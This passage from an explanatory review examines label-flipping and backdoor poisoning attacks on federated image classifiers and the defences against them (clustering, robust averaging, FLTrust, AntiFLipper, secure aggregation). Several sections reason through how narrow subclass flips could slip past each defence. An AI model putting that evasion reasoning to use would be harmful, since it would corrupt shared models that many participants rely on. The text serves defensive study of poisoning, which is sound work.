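| Cat and dog units | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| The other eight units | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The two complete updates are almost identical because changes in the earlier layers outweigh the rest and are nearly the same under both sets of labels. In the cat and dog units, the update from flipped labels is almost three times as large as the update from correct labels. The angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so the flipped labels push those units partly in the opposite direction.

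### Sorting updates by their output units

Tolpegin and colleagues had already based a detector on this part of the update. The detector takes each participant's changes to the output unit of the suspected class and applies principal component analysis, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. The server keeps two directions so that it can plot each update as a point. Over rounds 10 to 200, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster on both datasets, even when only one of the 50 participants (2%) was malicious and sent about 19 of the 950 plotted updates. If the server does not know which class to suspect, it makes one plot for each class.

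The paper includes the plots but gives no detection rate, and someone still has to decide which cluster is malicious. All the participants also had the same mixture of classes, which is unusual in practice.

Jebreel and colleagues automate both decisions. Their server adds up the size of all participants' changes to each output unit and takes the two units with the largest totals as the probable source and target classes. It then sorts the participants into two clusters by their changes to those two units and discards the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed, because participants who flip the same labels should resemble one another more than honest participants do. On CIFAR-10, with dogs relabelled as cats and data evenly spread over 20 participants, the method excluded every malicious participant even when half the participants were malicious.

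It also kept recall steady from round to round. With uneven data and 40% malicious participants, the standard deviation of recall for "dog" during training was 15% of the mean, compared with 28% with ordinary averaging and 14% with no attack and no defence.

Neither paper tests a subclass flip, and Jebreel and colleagues leave backdoor attacks to future work. Their method would probably have trouble with scattered green cars because, as the sums above suggest, the flipped labels change each update only slightly. The server might also examine the wrong units. A few flipped cars would add little to the totals for "car" and "bird", so the two largest totals would probably belong to classes that are hard to tell apart anyway, such as "cat" and "dog". The server would then sort the participants by their updates for "cat" and "dog" and discard some of them for reasons unrelated to the attack.

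Pooling each participant's updates over many rounds, as in the plots, should in principle help detect poisoning, because small shifts in a consistent direction add up while chance differences tend to cancel. But the shifts caused by an honest participant's unusual images would also add up.

### Robust averages and limits on update size

Some defences change how the server combines the updates, without trying to identify malicious clients. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Norm clipping scales down any update that exceeds a set size.

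These methods compare whole updates or treat every parameter alike, and a whole-class flip changes only a small part of a large network's update. Jebreel and colleagues found that the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all became less effective on CIFAR-10 as the share of malicious participants rose. On handwritten digits, with a network of only 22,000 parameters and evenly spread data, all three still worked well with 40% malicious participants, but only Multi-Krum did at 50%. Ordinary averaging also did well on the digits, so the task may have been too easy to show much difference between the methods.

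A limit on update size is unlikely to stop a whole-class flip either, because the two complete updates in the cat-and-dog comparison differed in size by less than 0.005%.

The edge-case experiments give the best evidence on narrow groups. Wang and colleagues had one malicious participant join every ten rounds and train on mislabelled photographs of Southwest aircraft. Norm clipping did not stop the attack, and neither did a version of the geometric median, which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the error still got through each time and accumulated. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack because training on the mislabelled photographs made the update unusually large.

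That seems to contradict the cat-and-dog comparison, where flipping labels hardly changed the update's size. The difference may be that CIFAR-10 already contains cats and the shared model has features for them, while the Southwest photographs came from elsewhere. An update trained on relabelled green cars might look more like the cat-and-dog case, so Krum's success against new images may not carry over to a pure subclass flip. The result also varied with the task. In a test on tweet sentiment, mislabelled data got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

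In 2026, *Beyond Corner Patches* reported that several robust averaging methods failed to stop backdoors based on natural-looking details such as sunglasses. The malicious participants in its experiments also changed how they trained, so the result does not show what effect mislabelled data alone would have.

FLTrust requires the server to have its own small, correctly labelled dataset. The server trains on this dataset and gives more weight to participants' updates that point in a similar direction to its own. In *Federated Art Chase*, FLTrust cut the success of the circle-to-donut flip from 12.6% to 0.8% when three participants were malicious. When all of them were malicious, it only delayed the attack, which reached 80% success in round 9 instead of round 7. Whether FLTrust would help with green cars presumably depends on whether the server's dataset contains any.

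### Asking participants to score the model

In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), the server relies on accuracy scores that participants report, instead of inspecting their updates. Each participant measures how accurately the current shared model predicts that participant's labels. A participant with flipped labels should report a low accuracy, because the predictions of a model trained mostly by honest participants won't match those labels. The server lowers its trust in participants who score below average, in proportion to the square of the gap, and excludes anyone whose trust falls below a cut-off in six rounds. The participants' devices must prevent them from falsifying the score.

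The researchers compared this method with eight others on CIFAR-10, with 20 participants. Eight of the participants swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. The table gives the shared model's average accuracy over 100 rounds, including the early rounds before a defence has had time to work. FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar to one another, FLAME combines clustering with added noise, and LFighter is a later defence that Jebreel and others published in 2024.

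| Method | Evenly spread data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| FLAME | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| FoolsGold | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

Four methods have nearly the same accuracy when the data is spread evenly across participants. Most methods lose accuracy when it is spread unevenly, and the detector from Tolpegin and colleagues loses almost 17 points. AntiFLipper identified all eight malicious participants in both settings, by round 15 with even data and by round 18 with uneven data, without excluding anyone else.

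However, swapping every label is much easier to detect than either attack discussed here. If the shared model is 70% accurate, a participant with all its labels swapped would report an accuracy close to zero, and under the paper's settings its trust would fall below the cut-off after about four rounds. If the participant only relabelled its cars as birds, and the model recognised 90% of cars, its reported accuracy would be about nine points lower than an honest participant's. Because the penalty depends on the square of the gap, its trust would take at least 170 rounds to fall below the cut-off, and the experiment lasted 100.

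Relabelling only green cars would leave almost no gap. With 2,500 images per participant, each would have one or two green cars, and relabelling them would lower its reported accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while honest participants differ by about one point by chance. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that participants who flip only some of their labels may escape detection.

### Honest participants with unusual data

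A defence that excludes unusual updates will also exclude some honest ones. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by giving correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest participants. Krum never chose an update from any of them. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of these participants were in the same round and their updates were similar to one another.

In a further test, one honest participant out of 90 had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of aircraft from WOW, another airline missing from CIFAR-10. Krum excluded both this participant and the attacker, and the final model recognised WOW aircraft poorly. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the attacker's error. Another defence, adding random noise to the shared model, weakened the attack but reduced accuracy more for Southwest aircraft than for ordinary ones.

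The same conflict affects other methods:

- FoolsGold assumes that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. When Jebreel and colleagues spread handwritten digits evenly, honest updates were so alike that it penalised them and let the attack succeed almost completely.
- AntiFLipper may exclude an honest participant whose images are hard to classify, because the participant will report a low accuracy in every round. Rahman and colleagues tested only one moderate degree of unevenness and say that stronger differences could cause such mistakes.
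- The clustering method of Jebreel and colleagues always forms two clusters and discards one of them, even if nobody is malicious.

Malicious updates are harder to tell from honest ones when they flip a subclass than when they flip a whole class. An update that lowers the score of every car contradicts almost every other participant's update, and few honest datasets would produce it. An update that changes only the prediction for one rare kind of car may be an attack or a correction. If the shared model classifies amphibious cars as ships, an honest participant with images of them will send an update that moves them from "ship" to "car". An attacker might send one that moves green cars from "car" to "bird". Both are small, unusual changes that no other participant supports, and the server cannot look at the images to tell them apart.

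Jebreel and colleagues handle separately the extreme case in which each participant has images of only one class. A person who has only photographs of birds will send updates that raise the score for "bird", much like an attacker who has relabelled cars as birds. For this case, their server sorts participants into clusters, choosing the number of clusters from the data. If two clusters have the same dominant class, the server discards the smaller one. With handwritten digits, this removed the attackers without excluding any honest participants, but it relies on each targeted class having more honest participants than attackers.

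### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal information about the images used to compute them, so some systems also hide individual updates from the server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the combined update. In a simplified version with two participants, both agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks random to the server, but the secret number cancels when the server adds the two updates.

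When the server cannot see individual updates, it cannot plot them, sort them into clusters, take their median or pick the ones closest together, which rules out most of the defences above. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that detecting an abnormal update is provably impossible unless the protocol itself includes a check, and they call building one securely and efficiently an open problem. Designers therefore must weigh the privacy of honest participants against the ability to find dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues note that the size of updates can be limited and noise added without revealing individual updates, but their experiments show the limits of these measures against attacks on rare groups.

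The server can still test the shared model on a small set of correctly labelled images and track the recall of each class from round to round. A whole-class flip strong enough to matter would lower the recall of the flipped class. The server also normally knows who took part in each round, even if it cannot read their updates. If the recall of "dog" repeatedly falls when the same participants take part, that is evidence against them. None of the studies above tests this method, which would need enough rounds to distinguish attackers from honest participants who happened to join the same rounds.

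As with any other model, testing the shared model for a subclass flip works only if someone thinks to test that subclass. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network gives a wrong answer on at least one input is NP-hard, and that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find errors confined to extremely rare inputs. These results concern a search through every possible image, so a server that has 50 photographs of green cars can still check how the shared model classifies them after each round.
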